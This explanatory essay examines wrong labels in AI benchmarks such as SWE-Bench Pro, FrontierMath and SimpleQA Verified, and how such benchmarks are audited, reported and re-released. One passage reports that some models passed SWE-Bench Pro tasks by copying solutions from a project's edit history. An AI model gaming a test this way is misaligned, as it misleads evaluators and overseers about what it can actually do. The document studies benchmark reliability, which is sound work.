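An auditor can save time by adopting the answer that several strong models share instead of reading each failure, but this can add more errors to the key than it removes. In the previous section's example, three models that share some of their mistakes all disagree with 69 of the 1,000 keys, of which 20 are wrong and 49 are right. If the auditor adopts the models' answer every time, the number of wrong keys rises from 30 to 59. Each model also gains 69 marks, only 20 of them for correct answers, because the old key had marked all three wrong on those questions.

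Other models that resemble the judges benefit too. Suppose model X is a newer version of one of the judges. It repeats their mistake on 40 of the 49 questions and answers the other nine correctly. Model Y, from an unrelated family, repeats the mistake on ten and answers 39 correctly. On these questions, Y is ahead of X by 30 marks under the old key and behind by 30 under the new one. Y loses six points relative to X on the full test because it answered more of these questions correctly. Adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ.

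This is a reason to be careful with the MedCalc-Bench labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro recomputed, because another Gemini model might well repeat some of its errors and be marked correct.

Using models to choose which questions stay in a test can also bias it. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, to 1,000. Much of this was ordinary cleaning of a set that had, for instance, 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. But when choosing among similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This has the opposite effect from letting models vote on the answer key, because it counts against the three models and any others with the same gaps in their knowledge.

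The results partly fit that pattern. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original test. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another of the three filter models, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. DeepSeek R1 so overtook Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Sonnet 4. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. Haas and colleagues also changed the mix of topics and answer types, which could explain some of the differences.

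### Developers who correct tests they compete on

A developer correcting a benchmark has a reason to notice the answer keys that lower its own model's score, and to stop looking once the score has improved. This can bias the test even if the developer is honest. AI developers commonly help make or fund benchmarks. Alibaba staff made HLE-Verified, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and OpenAI selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before reporting its own models' scores on them.

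*SimpleQA Verified* is another case, since Haas and colleagues, who did the cleaning, work at Google, and the top model on their test is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reconciling conflicting sources and accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 58.4. They then dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, which lowered it to 55.6. They give these intermediate scores only for Gemini, so a reader can't tell which steps helped or hurt its rivals. But they report the overall change for all 13 models, and Gemini's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points on the original test to 3.3 on Google's version, which is evidence against favouritism. The grading model was also OpenAI's, not Google's.

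Google had dealt with a similar conflict when it tested its medical model Med-Gemini on MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that at least three US physicians reviewed every question in the test set, not just the ones the model had failed. They answered each question and then judged the official answer. When the team excluded questions that the physicians unanimously considered incomplete, ambiguous or wrongly labeled, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.8%. Excluding questions by majority vote instead raised it to 92.9% but discarded up to 20.9% of the test.

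The best earlier result was 90.2%, from GPT-4 with special prompting. Moving from unanimity to a majority therefore raised Med-Gemini's score by more than its 0.9-point lead over GPT-4. The paper's main comparison uses 91.1%, the score on the original labels, and the paper reports the other figures separately. Comparing 92.9% with GPT-4's 90.2% would have been misleading, since the exclusions would presumably have raised GPT-4's score too.

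#### Scores on part of a test

Developers can also change a score by leaving items out for technical reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* announcement reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, based on only 477 of the 500 tasks. It adds that the score would be 52.1% if the other 23 counted as failures, so readers can see how much the omission could matter.

A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported a score of 74.9% on a fixed subset of 477 tasks and presented it as a new state of the art. On all 500 tasks, the score could have been anywhere from 71.5%, if GPT-5 had failed the 23 missing tasks, to 76.1%, if it had solved them all. That range makes any close comparison with a rival model uncertain.

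According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic, like OpenAI, left out some tasks when it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, although for later releases it repaired the environments and used all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16. That could shift a score by up to 3.2 points, but systems on the public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, and GPT-5 Mini's score there would change only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Excluding tasks for technical reasons therefore probably does little harm if they are about as hard as the rest. Developers could settle the question by naming the excluded tasks and giving the score with each one counted as a failure.

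#### Replacing the test

Switching benchmarks can have a larger effect than any of these changes. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, because some models had copied the solution from a project's edit history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

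The two tests differ in more than the loophole. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the leading models' scores fall within a 30-point range on SWE-Bench Pro but spread across 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from 39% to zero. The reason for the switch was sound and the new top entry was an Anthropic model, so the switch doesn't appear to favour OpenAI. But if the choice of test can change a system's score by 11 points, a developer with a system in the ranking shouldn't make that choice alone.

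A few weeks later, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out. The timing is a reason to read the audit closely, but it isn't evidence that the audit is wrong. OpenAI's reviewers looked for undeserved passes as well as unfair failures, and leading models' scores on the public tasks had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

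### Why developers should still do it

Barring developers from this work would be a mistake. They have thousands of answers from strong models, and many label errors first become visible in those answers. They can also pay several physicians or engineers to check each item, which few academic groups could afford.

They also have reasons to want a correct test. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to judge how dangerous its models might become. When it released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it said that the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of its "Medium" risk level for autonomy. A test that rejects working code makes a model look less capable than it is, so a company relying on that test could underestimate a risk. The same scores also appear in product announcements, so the motives are mixed.

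The strongest argument for letting developers correct labels is that others can check the corrections. If an answer key has C but a textbook shows that the answer is B, the key is wrong no matter who noticed. OpenAI worked with the original SWE-bench team on the Verified set and published all of the annotators' judgements, and Google published its revised questions and its evaluation code. However, a list of corrections shows only the errors that the developer chose to fix. To detect one-sided review, outsiders also need to know which items the reviewers read but left unchanged, and how they chose which items to review.

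### Safeguards

Blind review keeps a reviewer from favouring one side. The reviewer shouldn't know which model gave an answer or whether it passed, and should answer the question before seeing the key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) comes close to this. Two clinicians answered each of 319 MedQA questions without the key. GPT-4 had failed 80% of the questions according to the key, but the clinicians didn't know at first that the selection favoured hard ones. They did read GPT-4's answer, which may have influenced them. When both disagreed with the key, it was often unclear whether the key was wrong, the question was too hard, or the clinicians had applied British medical standards to an American exam.

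Blinding doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing which items to review. Even a fully blinded reviewer who receives only the 40 failures from the first example will still produce a score of 86%. The batch also needs a random sample of passes, and preferably failures from every model in the comparison.

Outside adjudicators address the conflict of interest. On CORE-Bench, Carlini reported the errors, but the benchmark's makers decided what to accept. Adjudicators also make mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking claims in long research reports, argues that even experts' one-pass labels are fragile, and that a panel is often impractical because so few people are qualified on a given topic. An adjudicator should therefore record the evidence for each decision so that someone who knows more can overturn it.

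Reporting scores from both before and after correction is the easiest safeguard, and it works best when it covers every model in the comparison, as in *SimpleQA Verified*. If one model has both scores and its rivals have only one, readers may compare scores based on different labels.

New test items can help settle any dispute that remains. CORE-Bench's developers held back a second set of tasks, based on different papers, to use once an agent passed 80%. If they finalize the grading rules before any agent attempts those tasks, the results won't depend on which agents' failures someone chose to review.

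## What happens when a user reports a wrong label?

Anyone who downloads a benchmark can find a wrong label, but only its maintainers can change the official copy. A user who finds one has to persuade somebody else to act, and who that is depends on the route:

| Route | Who decides | Is the report public? | What can stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue on the code repository | The maintainers | Yes, if the repository is | Nobody has to reply, and the maintainers can close the issue |
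| Discussion on the dataset's or paper's page | Whoever owns the page | Yes | The owner may not read it |
| Form or bounty run by the maintainer | The maintainer, or reviewers it appoints | Often not | The user can't see whether anyone is working on it |
| Public comment during peer review | The authors, who can withdraw, and the conference, which can reject | Yes, where the conference allows it | Reviewers can ignore it |
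| Published critique | Reviewers at a journal or conference | Yes, once it is out | Review takes months, and acceptance doesn't change the data |

A public report has some value even if the maintainers ignore it, because other users can read it and check the item themselves. A private form spares the maintainers a public argument, but if they don't act on the report, nobody else learns about the wrong label.

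Among the largest machine learning conferences, ICLR comes closest to having an official place for outside criticism, because it allows public comments on the review site OpenReview. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these comments carry little weight. They give the example of an ICLR 2025 submission that Schaeffer had said, in a comment, suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the submission, but the conference overruled the area chair and selected the paper for a Spotlight, a mark of distinction.

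### What a usable report contains

A maintainer should be able to confirm the fault without writing back to ask for details. A task in SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI later judged about 30% broken, makes a good example. It comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. One of Flipt's operators checks that a value is *not* in a list. The hidden test gives it the value 3 and a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects the answer "false". Since 3 isn't in the list, the answer should be "true". Flipt's developers had written the operator wrongly and fixed it later, but the benchmark's tests date from before the fix. A report could look like this:

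| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Item identifier | `flipt-cd2f3b0` |
| Version | Date of the download, and the commit (saved state) of the grading code |
| Fault | The test for "is not one of" expects "false" where the answer is "true" |
| Evidence | The value and the list, with a link to Flipt's own later fix |
| Proposed fix | Expect "true" and repair the gold patch to match, or drop the task |
| Reporter's stake | Whether the reporter has a system on the leaderboard, and whether it fails this task |

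If the maintainers applied the proposed fix only to the test, the gold patch would fail that test, because the patch contains the same mistake.

The version matters because maintainers sometimes edit a benchmark in place. The code page for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has no numbered releases, but in a notice dated 9 February the team announced that it had removed some outdated tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025. Someone working from a January copy could report a test that no longer exists.

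A stake doesn't make a report wrong, but it tells the maintainer to check for undeserved passes as well.

A user should also rule out their own mistakes before reporting a wrong label. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) describes a check of DeepSWE, Datacurve's coding benchmark. June Kim, an independent researcher, applied each task's reference solution and ran the task's tests, which should then pass. On the first run, all 113 tasks failed. Kim reasoned that 113 separate faults were far less likely than one shared fault, and found that the machine running the tests was missing a piece of software.

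After the repair, four tasks still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each alone. The report lists the four tasks and the benchmark commit on which they failed, but it doesn't identify the cause. A task could be broken, its test could be unreliable, or the software around it could have changed since release. The whole run took under an hour and cost less than a dollar.

This check takes little effort, so every maintainer of a coding benchmark should run it before release. But it can't detect tests that are too strict, like those for the `get_annotation` task, because the gold patch passes them.

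### SWE-Bench Pro: a report without a reply

Kim also audited all of SWE-Bench Pro. In a comment on a forum post about the benchmark, Kim wrote that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests required details such as exact class names. Kim had reported this in the project's repository and got no reply.

In February 2026, the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, a forum user posted the results of checking 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was weak tests. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation more than four months later, after its own audit.

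So outsiders were right that the benchmark had serious faults, but that doesn't confirm Kim's figure. In the audit, Kim judged 15–24% of the 731 tasks unsolvable, or about 110 to 175. Yet according to the code repository kimjune01's *swebench-pro*, Kim's own system solved 694 of 728 tasks (95.3%), after Kim left out three whose gold patches failed the official tests. Only 37 tasks were unsolved or left out, so the system must have solved at least 70 of those Kim had judged unsolvable.

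Memorization could explain this. Kim acknowledges that both models in the system may have trained on these public projects, and a model that has memorized the developer's class name can pass a test that nobody could pass from the description alone. The audit may also have been too strict, counting tasks as unsolvable when a careful programmer could have inferred the missing detail from nearby code. I expect some of both, but only a task-by-task comparison could settle it. A maintainer who received only the percentage would have had a lot of work to do before changing anything.

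Kim also had a stake, since dropping the 34 tasks that the system failed would have raised its score to 100%.

Scale AI's code page records two repairs in early 2026, so the lack of a reply doesn't show that the maintainers had abandoned the benchmark. The page gives no instructions for reporting a faulty task, but users' reports did eventually contribute to corrections. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a paper that started from 119 candidate reports, some from users and some from an internal review, and found that 102 tasks (14%) needed correction. In 75 of them, the tests were too narrow, which was also one of Kim's main complaints.

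### PRISM-Bench: withdrawn after five weeks

*PRISM-Bench*, a benchmark from Apple (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025), ended more quickly. It tested models on visual puzzles. In one task, the model receives a puzzle and a step-by-step solution meant to contain exactly one error, and must find the first wrong step. The reference label is the position of that step. A single unintended error earlier in the solution makes the label wrong, so a model that correctly points to that error is marked wrong.

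The *PRISM-Bench* team posted the paper on 27 October 2025 and submitted it to ICLR 2026. Lei Yang, a researcher, criticised the benchmark in a public comment on OpenReview. On the *PRISM-Bench* page at Hugging Face, another reader linked to Yang's comment, warned about the labels' error rate, and noted that the team had withdrawn the paper from ICLR. On 1 December the team withdrew the preprint too. The team wrote in its notice that the reference data for the error-finding task "contains hallucination introduced by gpt".

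Alfred Zhao, a forum commenter, mentions a second fault: the code passed the model the location of each image file instead of the image. The team mentions only the labels in its notice.

As others have retold the dispute, Yang had found six wrong labels in a sample of 20. That is 30%, but a sample of 20 leaves a wide range of possible error rates. A true rate $p$ is compatible with the sample, at 95% confidence, if the observed 0.30 lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

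$$|0.30 - p| \;\leq\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}}$$

This holds for every $p$ from about 15% to 52%. With 60 wrong labels in 200, the range would narrow to 24–37%. Both ranges assume a random sample. If the 20 items were ones a model had failed, the rate for the whole benchmark would probably be lower, as it was for ImageNet.

Six wrong labels in a sample of 20 are plenty for a first report. If only 5% of all the labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain six or more wrong ones about once in 3,000 tries. The sample was too small to correct anyone's score, but it gave the team good reason to check the rest.

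Yang had some advantages over Kim. The paper Yang wrote to the team about was still under review, so its acceptance was at stake, and few results yet depended on the benchmark. Kim's report concerned SWE-Bench Pro, which companies were already citing in their model announcements.

### Why reports go unanswered

Maintenance costs money, and a research grant may have ended by the time users find the errors. For the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours judging the faults flagged by an automated audit. At $100 an hour, that would be about $40,000, before any computing costs. Few university groups have that much to spend on a paper they have already published.

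Researchers also get little credit for finding or correcting errors. They can publish a new benchmark, but a corrected answer key is usually just a line in a change log. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who discovered that a new training algorithm had looked better than the standard one only because its inventors hadn't tuned the standard one properly. He thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this, so he never documented it outside Twitter.

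Maintainers may also worry about earlier results, because changing 50 labels makes every published score out of date, including those in their own paper, and moves some teams down the leaderboard. This motive is hard to document, because a maintainer who doesn't reply gives no reasons. Some reports are wrong or too vague to act on. A maintainer who had received Kim's first DeepSWE result, in which all 113 tasks failed, could reasonably have ignored it.

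The developers of SWE-bench Verified have fixed many faulty tasks over the years, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, but nobody can force a maintainer to act. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that machine learning conferences, unlike journals, have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no standard way to attach a correction to one. After a paper is accepted, only its authors can withdraw it.

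### A conference track for critiques

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. The track would review critiques of earlier papers by its own rules and publish them with the same prestige as other work. Reviewers would check whether the criticised authors knew of the objections and had a chance to respond, and those authors could take part in the review. The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper, as journals do with corrections.

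Schaeffer and colleagues argue for a separate track for critiques, although conferences already accept some, including an award-winning one that questioned years of progress in reinforcement learning. They say reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticised or have ties to it. Publishing in less prominent venues doesn't solve the problem, because few people read them. In one of their examples, a published critique had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

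Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposed rules would reject complaints about minor details and require critics to write about the research, not the researchers. That seems sensible, but a user who finds only a few wrong answer keys would still have to open an issue. The track would suit larger audits in which the errors change the conclusions, such as Jin and Zhu's study of text-to-SQL leaderboards.

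Critiques can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one whose authors claimed that a defence against manipulated images was ineffective, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Peer review would catch some of these mistakes, though the proposal is based on the premise that peer review misses many. The right of reply is probably the better protection, since the criticised authors know the work and have a motive to look for flaws in the critique.

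Much of the evidence for the proposal is anecdotal, as its authors admit. *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) adds another anecdote, about a critique the team had offered as a sample submission. The critique concerned an ICLR 2025 paper that presented min-p, a method for choosing the next word when a language model writes, as better than the alternatives. Schaeffer's team gave four such methods the same amount of tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and they performed about equally well.

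The min-p authors added data they had left out and retracted figures on how widely people used the method, but they kept their main claims. ICLR's chairs suggested posting a comment on OpenReview. Conferences rejected the critique more than once, and ICML 2026 sent it to an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". This is one side's account, and some reviewers had ordinary objections, such as that the recommended standards were already well known. Still, the critique had already led to corrections in the original paper, so it is a reasonable example of work that conferences have trouble finding a place for.

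NeurIPS has since adopted parts of the idea. Its Datasets and Benchmarks track became the Evaluations and Datasets track for 2026. In the call for papers, the organisers invite audits of existing datasets, negative results and studies of how benchmarks fail. They add in a blog post that a submission need not "beat a baseline". Accepted papers appear in the main proceedings, so auditing a benchmark can now earn the same credit as building one.

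NeurIPS is also trying out the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for repeating published experiments, as an official track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. For this year's conference, that must happen between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. The study's authors or a journal editor then nominate it, and the challenge's organisers make the final decision. The papers appear in the journal's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS.

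The reproducibility track covers only claims published since 2025, which rules out a new audit of MMLU, a benchmark from 2020. Both tracks run yearly, which is slow for benchmarks that can go out of date within months. Neither call provides for a formal reply from the criticised authors or a link from the original paper to the critique.

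## How should a shared benchmark be corrected and re-released?

Once a benchmark's labels are known to be wrong, its maintainers can edit the official file without telling anyone, publish a new numbered version, or retire the benchmark. If they do nothing, outsiders can publish a corrected copy.

| Course | Effect on past results | Effect on comparisons between papers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent repair in place | They go out of date without notice | Two papers can name the same test and have used different ones |
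| Numbered new version | They stay valid for the old version | Sound within a version; across versions, only after re-scoring |
| Corrected copy by outsiders | They stand, and people keep adding to them | Papers split between the original and the copy |
| Retirement | They stand, errors included | No new comparisons; the successor starts from nothing |

Correcting a benchmark without announcing it takes the least work but causes the most confusion later. Many users of the English–German translation test that Post described didn't know it had two versions. If two of their papers reported scores one point apart, readers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the systems or the test sentences.

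Maintainers can avoid most of this by keeping a public log, even if they go on editing the same file. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes such a log for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On 23 January 2026 Epoch AI reported faults in two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, and five entries got credit for the problem. The other fault was in the problem statement, which meant the models had answered a different question. Epoch AI therefore re-ran that problem for every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it.

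Xiao and Cai distinguished correcting an answer key from amending a task in this way. Skipping weak models as a shortcut was slightly unfair to them, but one problem is worth only about two points.

The log also records that in November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens to work with, without changing any problems. It re-ran only some recent, strong models, so the leaderboard mixed results from two budgets. The effect was probably small. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 on its medium setting scored 25% with the old budget and 29% with the larger one. It had run out of tokens on only 3% of problems, so some of the gain was probably luck.

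### FrontierMath, version 2

A log is enough for a few repairs, but by mid-2026 Epoch AI had far more to make to its FrontierMath benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which take specialists hours or days to solve (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Each answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object that a program can check, and a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. In November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. Version 1 eventually had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate level to advanced graduate work, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4.

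Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate changed a great deal over 19 months:

| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random subsample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Estimate at release, as recalled later | 7% |
| October 2025 | Errors known and not yet corrected | 2% |
| October 2025 | Deliberately cautious assumption | 10% |
| 11 May 2026 | Flags from an AI-assisted review | About a third |
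| 12 June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

Even the cautious assumption was too low by a factor of four, and Epoch AI doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a reviewer can't easily redo a solution that takes a specialist several days. Another is that models at first failed 98% of the problems, so a rejected answer was no reason to suspect the answer key.

The notice of 11 May, on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, called the flagged errors "fatal". Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. The final count was higher than the number of flags, so either the later work found more faults than it dismissed, or it also counted milder ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the totals:

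| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 42.7% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". One public sample problem, repaired in January, shows what such an error can look like. Its statement contained a mistake, and several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but not for the one its author intended.

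The errors also change the meaning of an earlier finding. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled all its runs of all models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, had been solved in at least one run. It guessed that the share solved would level off below 70% with repeated attempts. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were out of reach for the models of the time. The 2026 audit left 172 of the 300 problems in these tiers unchanged, also 57%. The models may have been close to the highest score that the answer key allowed, though the two sets of problems needn't be the same, since a model can solve a problem whose fault doesn't affect the answer. Some of the problems "out of reach" were probably faulty rather than too hard. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

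#### Why the scores rose so much

A handful of systems have scores on both versions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the version 1 scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, and The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, gives those for version 2. The table also includes a research system for mathematicians, which *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes, and GPT-5, whose re-scored results appear on Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page. (The 55% is the figure that appears to be for Tiers 1–3.)

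| System | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Tiers 1–3 | 27% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35% | 73% |
| AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 76% |

Gains of 20 to 40 points look suspicious, but simple arithmetic predicts most of them. Because the answers are so hard to guess, a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong key. As with coding benchmarks, the score is then about $a(1-e)$, the true accuracy times the share of sound problems. Taking the version 2 score as GPT-5.4 Pro's true accuracy, the expected scores on version 1 are

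$$0.825 \times (1-0.427) \approx 47\%, \qquad 0.585 \times (1-0.38) \approx 36\%$$

for Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. The actual scores were 50% and 38%. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore seems to solve the repaired problems about as often as the others, and it must have earned a few marks on faulty problems before the repair.

Removing problems also raised the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and on version 2 it solved 24 of 41. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, the rise breaks down like this:

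$$\frac{18}{48} = 37.5\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{18}{41} = 43.9\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{24}{41} = 58.5\%$$

The removals would account for about six points, and six newly solved problems for the other 15.

GPT-5.5 went from 17 solved problems to 30, a gain of 13, but Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4. At least one of the new successes must therefore have come from an unchanged problem, which can happen through luck on a new run or because of a different setting. The corrections can't explain the whole gain.

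#### Why the order hardly changed

Epoch AI says that models rank similarly on the two versions of FrontierMath, whereas Jin and Zhu's repairs to BIRD moved text-to-SQL systems five places on average. The type of answer probably explains the difference. A text-to-SQL system can make the same mistake as the annotator and be marked correct, but a mathematics model is very unlikely to arrive at the same wrong twelve-digit number as the answer key. Every model must therefore have failed most of the faulty FrontierMath problems, and problems that every model fails don't affect the ranking.

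Similar rankings can still differ near the top. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro was one problem ahead of GPT-5.5 in version 1 and six problems behind, out of 41, in version 2. The one-problem lead was never good evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro was better. The six-problem gap is more convincing but could still be partly luck.

#### What the version number prevents

*AI co-mathematician* came out in May 2026, a month before version 2, and its 48% was then a record. Epoch AI had entered the problems itself, so the system's developers never saw them. GPT-5.4 Pro had 38% at the time. In June, GPT-5.4 Pro's score became 59%. Anyone who compared that with the published 48% would think GPT-5.4 Pro had moved ahead, but it trails by about ten points on version 1 and 17 on version 2. (The comparison is uneven in either case, because the AI co-mathematician ran with its own tools and no limit on tokens.)

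Readers can avoid this mistake because Epoch AI kept version 1 online, labelled it "old", and linked to it from the version 2 page. It also re-scored older models on version 2. Six days after the release, The Aggregate Digest ranked GPT-5.4 Pro among 30 entries on Tier 4. GPT-5, from August 2025, has 22% there, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists 32% for that model, from December 2025. Readers can use these scores to track progress on version 2 starting with models that predate it.

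#### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns its 300 core problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Under the agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI has said it should have been more open with them. It may test any model and publish the results, but it can't show the problems and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent.

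In version 1, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI kept the rest to itself, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems that the company has seen:

| GPT-5.4 Pro, version 1 | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
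| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. But with only 53 and 20 problems held back, the check would not detect a modest advantage. The faulty answer keys in version 1 also add noise.

FrontierMath's ownership terms limit who can correct it. Outsiders could check BIRD's development set because anyone can download it, but they can't make a corrected copy of FrontierMath or check whether its 135 corrections are right. The log for version 2 includes totals, but not which problems were corrected or what was wrong with each. Epoch AI has a good reason not to publish the problems. It could still publish an identifier and a type of fault for each change, such as "ambiguous statement" or "wrong key", without revealing any problem's content.

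There is no sign that the revision favoured OpenAI. Claude Fable 5, from its competitor Anthropic, led both leaderboards when version 2 came out.

### Corrected copies by outsiders

Most of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, so outsiders could revise them. *HLE-Verified* did this in two stages. First, experts checked every question and its answer, with models as a cross-check, and passed 668 unchanged. Then other experts, working independently of one another, revised 1,143 faulty questions they thought they could fix, before a final decision on each. *HLE-Verified* published the other 689 separately as uncertain, with the reasons for the doubt.

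Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on items with a wrong question or answer, and by 7 to 10 points on the revised exam overall. If the whole overall gain came from those items, they would make up about a quarter of the exam (7/30 or 10/40). The team revised 46% of the questions, so many of the edits probably had little effect on scores.

The revised set, with 1,143 edited questions, is best treated as a new exam on the same material, and its scores should always be reported under the new name. The type of edit matters more than the number. Epoch AI corrected 40% of the problems that remain in FrontierMath, and few people would call the result a different benchmark. By Xiao and Cai's distinction, new answers alone would have left the exam the same, but rewritten questions amend it. Leaving out the 689 uncertain questions also changes the exam, because it removes more than a quarter of the questions,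 perhaps more in some subjects than in others. Of the questions that remain, 63% are revised.

A more practical weakness of any outside copy is that people keep using the original. MMLU-Redux, the hand-checked subset of MMLU from *Are We Done with MMLU?*, has been public since 2024, yet Yue and Vance were still finding wrong answer keys from its list in December 2026. Some developers report scores on the copy too. DeepSeek's January 2025 results for its R1 model listed MMLU, MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro as three separate benchmarks. Specialists will understand the distinction, but other readers may well take the three for the same exam and compare one model's score on one version with another model's score on a different version.

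GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned copy of GSM8K, came out late, when leading models already scored over 90% on the original. That made the copy useful for finding out which models really made mistakes, but it couldn't make the test hard again.

Corrected copies published by people other than the benchmark's maintainers are most useful when the maintainers have stopped replying or when they adopt the corrections. Until the maintainers adopt a set of corrections, anyone can publish another copy with different ones, and each copy spreads the published scores across more versions of the benchmark.

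### Retirement, and a successor that failed too

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation after its own audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Retiring SWE-bench Verified was reasonable, because repairing its tests wouldn't have removed the contamination. But retirement doesn't correct the old scores. OpenAI's announcement still lists GPT-5's score as 74.9%, and nobody can tell from it how GPT-5 would have done on sound tasks alone. Other organizations can also keep reporting scores after one company retires a benchmark. Epoch AI's page on GPT-5.2 still gives a SWE-bench Verified score of 74%, next to a best score of 83%.

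The choice of successor was the weak point, because SWE-Bench Pro gets its hidden tests in the same way and so was likely to have the same faults. OpenAI published its audit months after the recommendation, but a much smaller check would have been enough to reveal a serious problem. If 30% of tasks are broken, a random sample of 100 will usually contain between 21 and 39 broken ones. The day after the recommendation, a forum user posted the results of checking 100 tasks.

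SWE-Bench Pro has received nearly every kind of response at once: repairs in place by Scale AI, two repaired versions under new names, and a withdrawal by OpenAI. A score on "SWE-Bench Pro" now means little unless the paper specifies which tasks it used.

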